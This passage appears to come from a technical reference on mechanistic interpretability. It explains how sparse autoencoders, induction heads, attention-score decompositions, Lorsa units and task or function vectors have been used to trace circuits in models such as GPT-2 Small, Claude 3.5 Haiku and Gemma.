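The second test measures how well the features can be used to control the model. To change the order label from "answer first" to "answer second", the test subtracts the old feature and adds the new one. Ideally, the model then makes the same prediction as when it receives the actual activation from a prompt with the other order. For the SAEs, a search procedure chose which features to remove and add, so that a dictionary's score didn't drop just because its features represented different concepts from the researchers'.

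The third test checks whether features have readable meanings. For each feature, the researchers looked for a description, such as "the answer is Mary", that fits the prompts on which the feature is active. They scored the fit with F1, which is high only if the feature is active on most prompts that match the description and on few others.

| Test | Labelled dictionary | SAE trained on the task | SAE trained on web text |
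|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the behaviour | Good | Clearly worse, but usable | Worse again |
| Change one label | One feature out and one in, with over 80% agreement | Two to six changes, effective for order and slightly for the answer | Often 32 or more changes for a clear effect |
| Readable features | By construction | Many | Many, of similar kinds |

The figure of over 80 per cent excludes edits to the repeated name. In those cases, making no edit often already gave the right prediction, so the test could show little difference.

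The researchers also trained task SAEs whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values. These were much worse than ordinary task SAEs for controlling the model, but about as good as the SAEs trained on web text. This is worrying because most feature circuits in this reference come from dictionaries trained on general text. A feature can have a sensible label on the task and still be of little use for controlling the model's behavior.

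However, these SAEs differ from the ones that Ge and colleagues used. Each covers one 64-dimensional part of a single head instead of the output of a whole layer. The web-text versions have 8,192 features, of which between 20 and 90 per cent were almost never active. The researchers say that they didn't tune the SAEs exhaustively and that better ones may be possible.

### The same activation in two dictionaries

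Makelov, Lange and Nanda also tried a dictionary with separate features for a name in first place and the same name in second place. It could have captured a special representation of "Mary, first", but it gave almost the same reconstructions as the simpler dictionary. The reason is that the combined features came out roughly as a sum:

u_(Mary, first) ≈ u_Mary + ½ u_first

The other half of the order feature comes from the feature for the second name. An activation can therefore have two good descriptions that share no features, so different features are weak evidence of different mechanisms. But a description can also be wrong. For example, a dictionary with one label each for the first, second and third name in the sentence fitted the model poorly.

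The labelled features let the researchers split up attention scores without an SAE. For name mover 10.0, only three kinds of interaction stood out. The order feature in the query interacts with the order feature in the key at both names. This supports the match between query and key that Ge and colleagues traced, although the label "first or second" can't show what the marks on the names mean. The repeated name in the query also lowers attention to the same name in the key, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

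The third interaction was new. The query of head 10.0 also contains the answer, which lowers the head's attention to the answer. This information comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which copy "Mary" to the last word before layer 10 runs. Since head 10.0 attends less to both names, it has to rely on their order to tell them apart. Neither layer 9 name mover works this way.

Ablating the answer's features in this query changed the logit difference by about 0.5, compared with an average of 3.3 for the whole model. This meets the standard for an added mechanism, although the features came from labels, not an SAE. The mechanism might also help explain backup behaviour. If the heads in layer 9 fail to copy the answer, the signal that holds back head 10.0 disappears, and that head may copy the answer more strongly.

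The SAEs suggest that features of induction head 6.9 indicate which name comes second, while those of heads 5.5 and 5.8 are active when the answer comes first. The circuit may therefore use the same heads for both name orders but rely on each to a different degree.

### Features that go missing and features that multiply

The queries of head 10.0 also exposed two problems with SAEs, one of which the researchers call occlusion. Ablating either name in these queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so an SAE should learn features for both. The task SAEs learned a feature for nearly every name as the answer, but for at most 22 of the 216 names as the repeated name.

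Larger dictionaries, longer training and different sparsity penalties didn't solve the problem. A lack of data was not the cause, because the training set had 100,000 examples, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order.

The SAEs may find the answer more often than the repeated name because the answer's labelled features are slightly larger in these queries. When the researchers subtracted a growing share of the answer's features from the activations, the SAEs found fewer features for the answer and more for the repeated name. A similar effect appeared in an artificial dataset whose features differed only in size, at least under a strict definition of finding a feature. An SAE can therefore miss a variable that is as important to the model's computation as the one it finds.

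The second problem, over-splitting, affects name order. Order has only two values, but the task SAEs often used ten or more features for it. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts with the same order, and the groups had little overlap and no clear meaning. SAEs with different random starts or training data found similar features more often than chance would predict, so the splitting isn't just noise.

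Splitting one feature into many can even give an SAE a lower training loss. The researchers simulated activations as two overlapping clouds of points, where the natural dictionary has one feature per cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 features, with directions drawn at random from the clouds, had a lower loss than the two-feature dictionary at every sparsity penalty they tried, and more data would not change this. They add that an SAE that splits a binary label hasn't necessarily failed, because the label might not be part of the most compact description of the activations.

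Over-splitting matters for the comparison by Ge and colleagues because if a dictionary can use ten features for one name order, two prompts with that order may activate different ones. A fair comparison needs several prompts with each order, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave the ball to" alongside the "John and Mary" prompt, and should count only differences that are larger between orders than within them. The features Ge and colleagues describe have labels that make sense in terms of the sentence, unlike the features in the over-split groups. This is some evidence that their features are not over-split.

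Occlusion affects what we can infer from a gap in a circuit. The S-inhibition heads also pass on the identity of the repeated name, but none of the main features that Ge and colleagues list at "to" carry it. Their SAEs may have missed it, or it may be absent because the listed features explain why the name movers attend to "Mary", while the identity of "John" works by lowering attention to "John". To see it, one would also have to split up the attention score for "John".

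### Finding the heads with SAE codes

Finding the right heads doesn't require readable features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) used an SAE to recover the head-level circuit without working out what the SAE's features mean.

They trained one SAE with 200 features on the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, using only ten prompts. Half were normal, such as "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to". In the other half, a third name replaced the second "Elon", so there was no clear answer. For each head and prompt, they averaged the output over all words and kept only the index of the most active feature, which they call a code.

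A head then gets a score for how many of its codes occur only on normal prompts:

score = (codes only on normal prompts) / (all codes the head uses)

If a head uses codes 4, 17 and 80 on normal prompts and codes 4 and 9 on altered ones, two of its four codes appear only on normal prompts, so its score is 0.5. O'Neill and Bui rescale the scores and assign every head above a threshold to the circuit. The process takes seconds and needs no ablation.

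Their circuit has 40 heads. To test it, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from prompts that repeated the other name.

| Heads left unchanged | Number | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 144 | 3.55 |
| Circuit of Wang and colleagues | 26 | 4.11 |
| Circuit of O'Neill and Bui | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random heads outside the new circuit | 40 | −2.23 |
| None | 0 | −3.55 |

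The new circuit performs slightly better than the whole model but worse than the known circuit, even though it has at least 14 more heads than the known circuit. The test also relies partly on the known answer, since O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold that gave the best match to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. For a behaviour without a known circuit, they would have to set the threshold another way.

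The 40 heads include both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which an earlier automatic method found only when its threshold was so low that it also included many irrelevant heads. The codes can pick them out because the score measures whether a head behaves differently on the two kinds of prompt, not whether it helps the right answer. The graphs of Ge and colleagues leave out these heads because they include only what helps the right answer.

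It isn't clear how much the SAE contributes. O'Neill and Bui also ranked heads by how much their average raw output differed between normal and altered prompts. With ten prompts, this worked less well than using the codes. With about 500, a randomly chosen head from the circuit ranked above a randomly chosen head from outside it 80 to 85 per cent of the time. The raw outputs therefore contain much of the same information, but it takes more examples to find it.

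The method also discards most of the information needed to compare the two name orders. It averages over words, which removes the position where a head acts, so the codes can't distinguish a mark on "Mary" from a query at "to". O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that people may find the codes hard to interpret.

### Directions from a head's own weights

The method of Franco and colleagues does the reverse. It keeps the positions and the signals, but doesn't train an SAE. The matrices that compute a head's queries and keys can be multiplied into a single matrix, Ω = W_Qᵀ W_K. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts, which turns the attention score into

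score_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

Each term pairs a direction u_k at the position the head attends from with a direction v_k at the position it attends to, and σ_k sets the strength of the pair. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 pairs. If two of them contribute 7 of the 8 points in an attention score, a researcher can ignore the rest and look for the earlier heads that write along the directions in those two pairs.

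The sum is exact, so this step has no error node, and no training run can occlude or split a direction. But the directions come from the weights of one head and are not guaranteed to represent one concept each, and researchers still have to label the signals.

Franco and colleagues found a split by name order in GPT-2 Small that agrees with Ge and colleagues' finding on the main point, so the difference isn't limited to one pair of sentences or one set of SAEs. The label "second item in a parallel pair" is also close to "consecutive entity". The vaguer labels for answers that come first are understandable, because the model has not yet reached the second item at that point in the sentence.

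## How a repeated pattern is matched and copied

The induction heads that take part in the name task also work on ordinary text. If an article mentions "Harry Potter" and later repeats "Harry", they make "Potter" a likely next word. In general, they predict B after the sequence A B … A, where A and B can be any two tokens. Researchers often test this with random tokens so that the model can't rely on phrases it learned in training. Ge and colleagues mention a common belief that circuits of this kind account for most in-context learning, a large model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt.

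### Two heads in two layers

Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2021 how small attention-only models match and copy a repeated pattern. In their account, this takes two attention heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues looked for the copying head, called an induction head, in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

To predict B after the second A in the sequence A B … A, some head has to attend to the earlier B. Before any attention layer has run, the residual stream at B contains only B and its position, with no information that A preceded it. A previous-token head in one layer attends from B to A and writes to the stream at B that the previous token was A. An induction head in a later layer then computes its query from the second A and its key from that information at B. The query and key match, so the head attends to B. Its value and output matrices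 copy B to the position of the second A, which raises B's logit.

This simple account explains a lot, but it doesn't explain how much of the earlier text has to match, or why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same job.

### An attention score as a sum over pairs of features

The matching step takes place in the attention score, which is a product of a query and a key. If we write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum as well:

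score_ij = Σ_p Σ_q f_p(x_i) f_q(x_j) (W_Q v_p) · (W_K v_q) + rest

Here v_p is the direction of feature p and f_p(x_i) is its activation at position i, where the head attends from. The same notation applies to feature q at position j, where the head attends to. The rest consists of terms that involve a constant or an error node. The last factor in the double sum depends only on the model's weights, so a pair of features that attracts attention in one prompt will do so in others, apart from the effects of normalisation and, in many newer models, of the distance between the two tokens.

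Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Web" feature has activation 5 at the current token, a feature for "the previous token was 'Web'" has activation 4 at an earlier token, and the fixed weight for the pair is 0.3. The pair adds 5 × 4 × 0.3 = 6 to the earlier token's attention score. If nothing else contributes and 20 other tokens score 0, the softmax gives the earlier token an attention weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 0.95.

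If one of the other 20 tokens also scored 6, the first token's weight would drop to 0.49, even though its own list of pairs would be unchanged. Kamath and colleagues call this a limitation of the method, because explaining why a head attended to one token may require knowing why it didn't attend to another. They can compute the terms for every token, including the negative ones, but have to search by hand for the inhibitory effects that matter.

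With 50 active features at each position, a single attention score has 2,500 feature pairs, so researchers list only the largest. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives some evidence that a short list can be enough. In a toy model, attention broke down into a few large terms only when a relevant pair of features was present. In Pythia, the breakdown generally became sparser during training.

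### "WebM" traced through features

Ge and colleagues applied the formula to this text in GPT-2 Small: "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The tokenizer splits "WebM" into two tokens, "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", they picked out a feature that raises the logits of single capital letters and traced where its activation came from.

Most of the activation came from the first "M". One feature of "M" in the output of the first MLP layer supplied 35.0 per cent of it. Seven others, active either on "M" in particular or on any single capital letter, supplied another 33.0 per cent. Most of these contributions passed through head 5.1, an induction head.

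To see why head 5.1 attended to "M", Ge and colleagues split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The top pairs each combined a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a feature at "M" that marks the previous token as "Web". The features at "M" came mainly through head 2.2, which they take to be a previous-token head. Head 2.2's attention to the previous token depended on features from the first attention layer that collect information about position.

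| Two-head account | Features in the "WebM" trace |
|---|---|
| A previous-token head records A at B | Head 2.2 activates "previous token was 'Web'" features at "M" |
| An induction head matches the second A with that record | In head 5.1, a "Web" feature pairs with the "previous token was 'Web'" features |
| The induction head copies B | Features of "M" activate a feature that promotes capital letters |

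Each row describes the same step in two ways, so the trace mostly restates Elhage and Olsson's account in new terms. The third row adds a small refinement. Part of the information moved forward is a category (a single capital letter), and the feature it activates promotes capital letters in general. If that feature is labeled correctly, other features must help to choose "M" over other letters.

The percentages come from a sum on this one text, not from an intervention, so they don't show how much the prediction of "M" would fall if one part were missing.

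### A feature for "board"

Kissane and colleagues examined an induction feature from an SAE on the second attention layer of GELU-2L, a small two-layer model. The feature is active on a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text, such as the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black", and it makes "board" more likely to come next. They found hundreds of similar features, each promoting a different token.

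They checked the label in two ways. The first tested specificity, meaning whether the feature is active only where the label applies. They wrote a simple rule to detect the pattern "X board … X" and compared its matches with the feature's activations. The rule nearly always matched where the feature was strongly active, but the feature was sometimes weakly active where the rule didn't match.

The other check was for sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active wherever its label applies. A sample of a million tokens contained 68 places where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. The researchers read all 68 and judged that "board" would have been a poor prediction there, often because induction favored another token even more strongly.

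Sixty-eight in a million isn't a miss rate, because the pattern must be rare. The explanation for the 68 suggests that the feature tracks what the model has selected to copy, not just whether the pattern is present. The softmax could cause this, because a head that attends strongly to one match has little attention left for another.

The rule that a head copies whatever it attends to covers every token, while hundreds of such features list its cases one by one. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report evidence in *Progress on Attention* that these cases belong together. They trained multitoken transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features that each use their own mix of the layer's heads. In an 18-layer model, the induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had almost the same mix of heads.

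Features with the same mix of heads have the same attention pattern, so they can differ only in what they copy. We would expect such features if a dictionary had divided one general copying operation by content. But when Jermyn and colleagues grouped all the features by their mix of heads, the groups came in every size, and they found no clear boundary between broad copying and narrower behaviour. They ask readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

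### Most heads seem to have several jobs

Kissane and colleagues also used features to study what each head in GPT-2 Small does. They needed a way to assign features to heads because each of their SAEs covers a whole layer.

They train each SAE on the outputs of the layer's 12 heads placed end to end, before the output matrix mixes them. Each head supplies 64 numbers, for a total of 768. A feature's direction is therefore also a list of 768 numbers, and it divides into 12 pieces, one per head. Head k's share of the feature is

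h_k = ‖d_k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_j‖

where ‖d_k‖ is the length of the piece for head k. If one piece has length 0.98 and the other eleven have length 0.06 each, the first head's share is 0.98 / 1.64, or 0.60.

This share depends only on the SAE's weights. For a particular prompt, Kissane and colleagues also compute how much each head, or each earlier token, contributed to the feature's activation. Both calculations are exact sums once the attention pattern is fixed.

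They then examined the ten features with the highest share for each of the model's 144 heads. For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 had features with no obvious connection, which suggests that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different jobs. Kissane and colleagues note that earlier work had suggested heads often have several unrelated roles. This result adds a rough estimate of how common that is in one small model.

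The number depends on what a reader regards as related. Kissane and colleagues say they may have missed some heads with a single job, because ten features might not be enough to reveal an abstract pattern, or the SAE might have learned a misleading feature. They also say their method can't prove that any of the 14 heads has only one job.

The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers confirmed both roles without using an SAE. They made a set of texts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Head 10.2 had the largest effect on the model's loss for both tasks. Someone studying only one of the tasks would have seen a clear role for the head and might have named it after that role.

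### Long matches and short matches

It is puzzling that models have so many induction heads. In layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, heads 5.1 and 5.5 both do induction. Kissane and colleagues read the top features for each head and found that those of head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row had matched earlier text. In the text A B C … A B, for example, both A and B match before the model predicts C. The features of head 5.5 did not require a two-token match.

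Two tests that didn't use an SAE supported the difference. Kissane and colleagues made sequences of random tokens in which the matching stretch was one token long, two tokens long, and so on. They measured each head's induction score, the average attention it gives to the token that should come next. Head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 for a match of one token, but its score rose sharply to over 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 for a single token and improved only moderately as matches got longer.

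The second test used passages of real text where at least two tokens matched. The repeated A was replaced with a random token, so that only B still matched. The average score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 kept an average score of 0.43.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues had already found long-prefix induction without using features, in a two-layer attention-only model (*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, 2023). Both of that model's induction heads used long matches. Kissane and colleagues refined this finding by showing that the two heads in GPT-2 Small have different roles. Reading features suggested the refinement, but the evidence comes from attention scores, which can be measured without a dictionary.

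The division of labour also helps explain why Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task includes head 5.5 but not 5.1. In that task, the repeated "John" follows different words each time, so only one token matches.

The "WebM" trace runs through head 5.1, but it fits less well with the idea that this head depends on longer matches. The text contains a longer match, since "in" comes before "Web" both times, but the pairs that Ge and colleagues report involve only "Web". If head 5.1 depends on the longer match, its score should also contain a contribution from "in", which may be further down the list. Replacing the first "in" with another word would show how much of the attention to "M" depends on it.

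A sum of pairs can produce this kind of difference between heads. Suppose each matching token adds 3 to one head's score and 5 to another's, and 50 other tokens score 0. The first head gives the right token a weight of 0.29 after one match and 0.89 after two. The second gives it 0.75 after one match and nearly 1 after two. In this example, the head that appears to require a long match just gains less from each matching token. It is not known whether heads 5.1 and 5.5 differ in this way, because the two tests measure attention without splitting it into pairs.

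Match length may not explain all the apparent redundancy. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE jointly on the value vectors of the two layers with the clearest induction heads. At the same error, it needed about half as many active features as two SAEs trained on the layers separately. The two layers must therefore move some of the same information, although the SAE covered all the heads in both layers, not just the induction heads.

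### What frozen attention leaves out

Feature circuits traced with fixed attention patterns cannot show the matching step. *Circuit Tracing* fixes attention patterns, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for Gemma-3-4B.

For induction, that removes half of the mechanism, as the "Aunt Sally" prompt showed. Kamath and colleagues give another example, a multiple-choice question in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from "(A) 1776", "(B) 1945" and "(C) 1865". The original graph has a direct edge from the letter "B" in the list to the answer "B". The same edge would appear if the model had chosen "B" for its position in the list.

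The graphs also add together the contributions of all the heads that carry an edge, and separating them is hard. If two features are five layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one of the 12 heads or skip attention at each layer, so there are 13⁵ (371,293) possible paths.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The part of an edge that head h carries is then

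a_s a_t (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) A_h

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, W_O and W_V are the head's output and value matrices, and A_h is the attention weight between the two positions. They call this the head loading. It points to the heads that matter for an edge, and the formula for pairs of features then shows why those heads attended where they did.

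The drawback is that edges through the MLP layers are no longer exact and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because transcoder-like replacements for the attention layers, or SAEs on their outputs, left errors that built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

### "Aunt Sally" with the matching step included

Given the earlier "Aunt Sally" prompt, which breaks off after the second "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". A small set of attention heads carries "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores contain two kinds of match, one favouring any name and the other favouring the names of aunts and uncles.

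The record at the first "Sally" comes from another set of heads, which turn an "Aunt" feature into a feature for "the last token was 'Aunt'". This is the previous-token step. Ge and colleagues found that the attention in this step came from position features in GPT-2 Small, but in Haiku it comes mainly from pairs that combine a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a feature at "Aunt" for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads seem to link a name with its title, which happens to be the previous token.

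That contrast is tentative because Kamath and colleagues set aside the effect of position, which they expect to matter, for instance when the text contains several names with titles. Leaving out competing information could make features for content look more important than they are.

To test the matching step, they chose the heads with high loadings for this edge, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of those heads and left the copied values alone. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. They had to change many heads to get this result, apparently because later heads began to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they fixed the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

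The induction-head account therefore broadly holds in a much larger model, but the matching is different. In the textbook version, the head compares the identity of one token with a record of another. Here, part of the comparison concerns what sort of name "Sally" is. An intervention supports this refinement, although both the features and their labels come from an SAE. A prompt that mentions both "Aunt Sally" and "Uncle Tom" before the final "Aunt" would show how much the category contributes. If the match depended mostly on category, the head should also attend substantially to "Tom".

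A longer name shows how several matches combine. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the answer is "Sue". Features for "Mary" in the query match features for "the token after 'Mary'" in the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong terms that pair one kind of feature with the other, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt". The score seems to add up independent matches, so a head could respond more strongly to a longer match.

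### Mechanisms that a fixed pattern would hide

In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature in that option's keys. They tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues tested the feature's role by suppressing it on option B (1945) and adding it to A or C. How the model identifies 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error nodes obscure the inputs from the question.

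When asked "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and if "yellow" becomes "red" it answers "No". The researchers found one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together. Another group, the discordance heads, does so when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

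The original kind of graph would have been very misleading here. The two versions of the question get different answers because different heads carry the edges. In both versions, the edges start from fairly similar features on "banana", and these features don't explain the difference.

Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads and added a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could also change the answer, and that test doesn't depend on a feature label. The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", the concordance head attends more strongly from "23" to "5" than to "6" in the false version.

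This relies on the same operation as induction, a comparison between two positions inside an attention score, but it isn't induction because nothing repeats and the heads don't copy an answer. It is also more plausibly an added mechanism than anything in the "WebM" or "board" examples. A list of the important heads would have included these two groups without showing what they compare.

### Smaller units for attention itself

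The work above explains existing heads in terms of features, but if most heads do several things, it might be better to replace the heads too. Jermyn and colleagues tried this by training a layer with many more heads, each much simpler, to imitate an attention layer. They saw some heads that appeared to do induction, but the results were messy and they couldn't get the training to work well.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further with a design they call Lorsa. It replaces the 12 heads in each attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which only 64 are active at any token. Each new head writes along a single direction, so its output comes down to one number:

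z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j)

Here w is the single direction the head reads at each earlier position. The sum shows how much each earlier token contributed and involves only one attention pattern, whereas an SAE feature can depend on all the heads in a layer.

Many of the new heads do induction only for a narrow category, such as last names, abbreviations or Italian words. One handles only the word "you". Its attention depends on a match between a feature for the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and two kinds of feature at the earlier position, one for "the previous token was 'thank'" and one for "you" itself.

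The last of these is not part of the two-head account, in which a head finds where to copy from regardless of what it will copy. It may partly result from the design, because attending to other words would not help a unit that can only write "you". But Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that where a head attends is related to what it moves. Their multitoken transcoders, which learn both jointly, mostly did better than SAE features learned without information about attention.

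In the original model, Pythia-160M, two induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7, divide the work of the "you" unit almost equally, so neither head alone would be a good description of how the model predicts "you". According to He and colleagues, about a quarter of their units are spread over several heads in this way. Jermyn and colleagues have related evidence. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked worse.

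The new units were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In 24 automatic comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. However, its heads don't have fully separate attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, groups of 64 heads share query and key weights, because the imitation got noticeably worse when each head had its own smaller query and key space. He et al. suggest that some units may need the larger space, such as those for induction, which must match many different previous tokens.

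Other researchers simplify attention without building a dictionary of heads. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small subspaces of several dimensions in which queries and keys line up, and find some that correspond to categories of meaning. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. On ten graphs, the altered model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. Its circuits are therefore easier to read, but they belong to the altered model rather than the original. *interpreting lm parameters* describes a third approach, which splits up a model's weights and can therefore treat attention and MLP layers the same way. Earlier work used a method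 of this kind to find induction heads in a toy model.

By April 2026, researchers could combine Lorsa with transcoders in one graph. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that does this for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, using replacement layers from the research group OpenMOSS. For each attention unit, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to that unit's attention.

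Such graphs could in principle represent the whole two-head circuit at the level of features, but nobody seems to have assembled it from Lorsa units yet. He et al. looked for units that feed the queries or keys of later units, as a previous-token head feeds an induction head, but their early attempts failed.

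## How few-shot prompts set a task

A few-shot prompt gives a model several worked examples and then a new input. After "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the next word should be "slow". Copying by induction can't produce this answer, because "slow" appears nowhere in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, then give the opposite of "fast".

### A vector that replaces the examples

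In 2023, two teams independently found that a single vector can replace the examples in a few-shot prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, by Hendel, Geva and Globerson, proposed that the model works in two stages at the final arrow. The earlier layers compress the examples into a task vector that doesn't depend on the new input. The later layers then apply this vector to the input without using the examples directly.

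This is hard to test because the final arrow can attend to both the examples and the input at every layer. The team therefore ran the model on examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" followed by a dummy input, "Plum →", and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's residual stream at the same layer with the recorded vector. The second run has no examples and the vector contains nothing about corn, so the model can reliably answer "Yellow" only if the vector specifies the task.

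Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept 80 to 90 per cent of ordinary few-shot accuracy, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with neither examples nor the vector. The vector can also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense but the inserted vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. It followed the vector 77 and 78 per cent of the time for two other pairs of tasks.

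In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. For each of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they averaged the head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then mismatched the examples in a prompt, as in "hot → small, big → cold, fast →", so that it no longer showed the task. They replaced the head's output on this prompt with the average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. If the probability of "slow" rose from 0.10 to 0.25, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt.

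The ten heads with the highest average scores attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, here "cold" and "small". The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is the task's function vector. Adding it to the residual stream at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, averaged over six tasks. Adding the average of the whole residual stream raised it to only 9.5 per cent. These figures cover only inputs that GPT-J gets right with ten examples. They aren't comparable with those of Hendel and colleagues, who overwrite the stream instead of adding to it.

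The antonym vector also works outside the arrow format. With the prompt 'The word "x", means', it raised the rate at which GPT-J produced the opposite of x from 1.5 to 55 per cent. Function vectors have much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in later layers and don't contain the answer. They often encode the words a task can output, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone isn't enough to rebuild a working vector.

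Most of these heads are not induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of each kind had no heads in common. Ablating function vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads, provided the top function vector heads stayed intact. This is evidence against the view that induction accounts for most in-context learning, at least for few-shot tasks. However, many function vector heads start out as induction heads early in training.

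### Taking a task vector apart

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how a model forms its task vector or how it uses it. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to study both questions. They worked with Gemma-1 2B, an open model from Google with 18 layers. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the residual stream, another on the attention output, and a transcoder. Their 23 tasks include antonyms, capital cities and translation. For each task, they averaged the residual stream at the arrows in layer 12.

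This average activated more than ten SAE features, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the SAE's reconstruction worked noticeably worse than the original vector. One reason is that an average over many arrows is unlike the single activations the SAE was trained on.

Their solution, task vector cleaning, starts from the SAE's list of features and adjusts the weights w_i to minimise

L(w) + λ Σ |w_i|

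Here L(w) is the model's loss on the correct outputs when the prompt contains no examples and the researchers add the weighted sum of features at the arrow. The second term is a sparsity penalty like the one in SAE training. If λ is 0.01, a feature with a weight of 2 adds 0.02 to the total, so it is kept only if removing it would raise the loss by more than 0.02. Cleaning removed about 70 per cent of the active features in Gemma-1 2B while maintaining or improving the vector's effect. It also worked in Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2.

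Some of the surviving features are clearly connected to the task, and Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In ordinary text, they are most active just before a task is completed, so the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples usually improved only one task or a group of similar tasks. The published chart makes the features look more specific than they are, because it sets small effects to zero and leaves out weak features. In the unfiltered version, only a few features from each vector can improve the task on their own.

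The researchers also subtracted one feature at every arrow in prompts with 32 examples. The harm was much less selective than the effects of adding features, and subtracting features with no specific task also did substantial damage. Adding an execution feature can start a task, but there is weaker evidence that the model depends on that feature when the prompt contains examples. Cleaning doesn't test this dependence, since it selects features by their effects when added.

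### Features that mark a completed example

To find out what activates the execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted the feature-circuit method of Marks and colleagues. They merged positions of the same type, so a feature has one node for all the arrows and another for all the example outputs. They also scored the model on every output after the first, because scoring only the last gave too much weight to copying.

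Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6. This score covers only layers 10 to 17, with the rest of the model left intact, because the estimated effects were unreliable in early layers. Marks and colleagues needed to ablate only tens of nodes to destroy performance, but the researchers here had to ablate several hundred, possibly because there were often several competing features for the same task.

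The circuits contained a second family, which they call task-detection features.

| | Task-detection features | Task-execution features |
|---|---|---|
| Layer studied | 11 | 12 |
| Main position in a few-shot prompt | Example outputs | Arrows |
| Share of total activation there | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| Position in ordinary text | The word that completes the task | Just before the task is completed |

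To steer with a detection feature, the researchers put a fake example in the prompt and added the feature at the example's output. This mostly improved performance on the task matching the feature, with some spillover between similar tasks.

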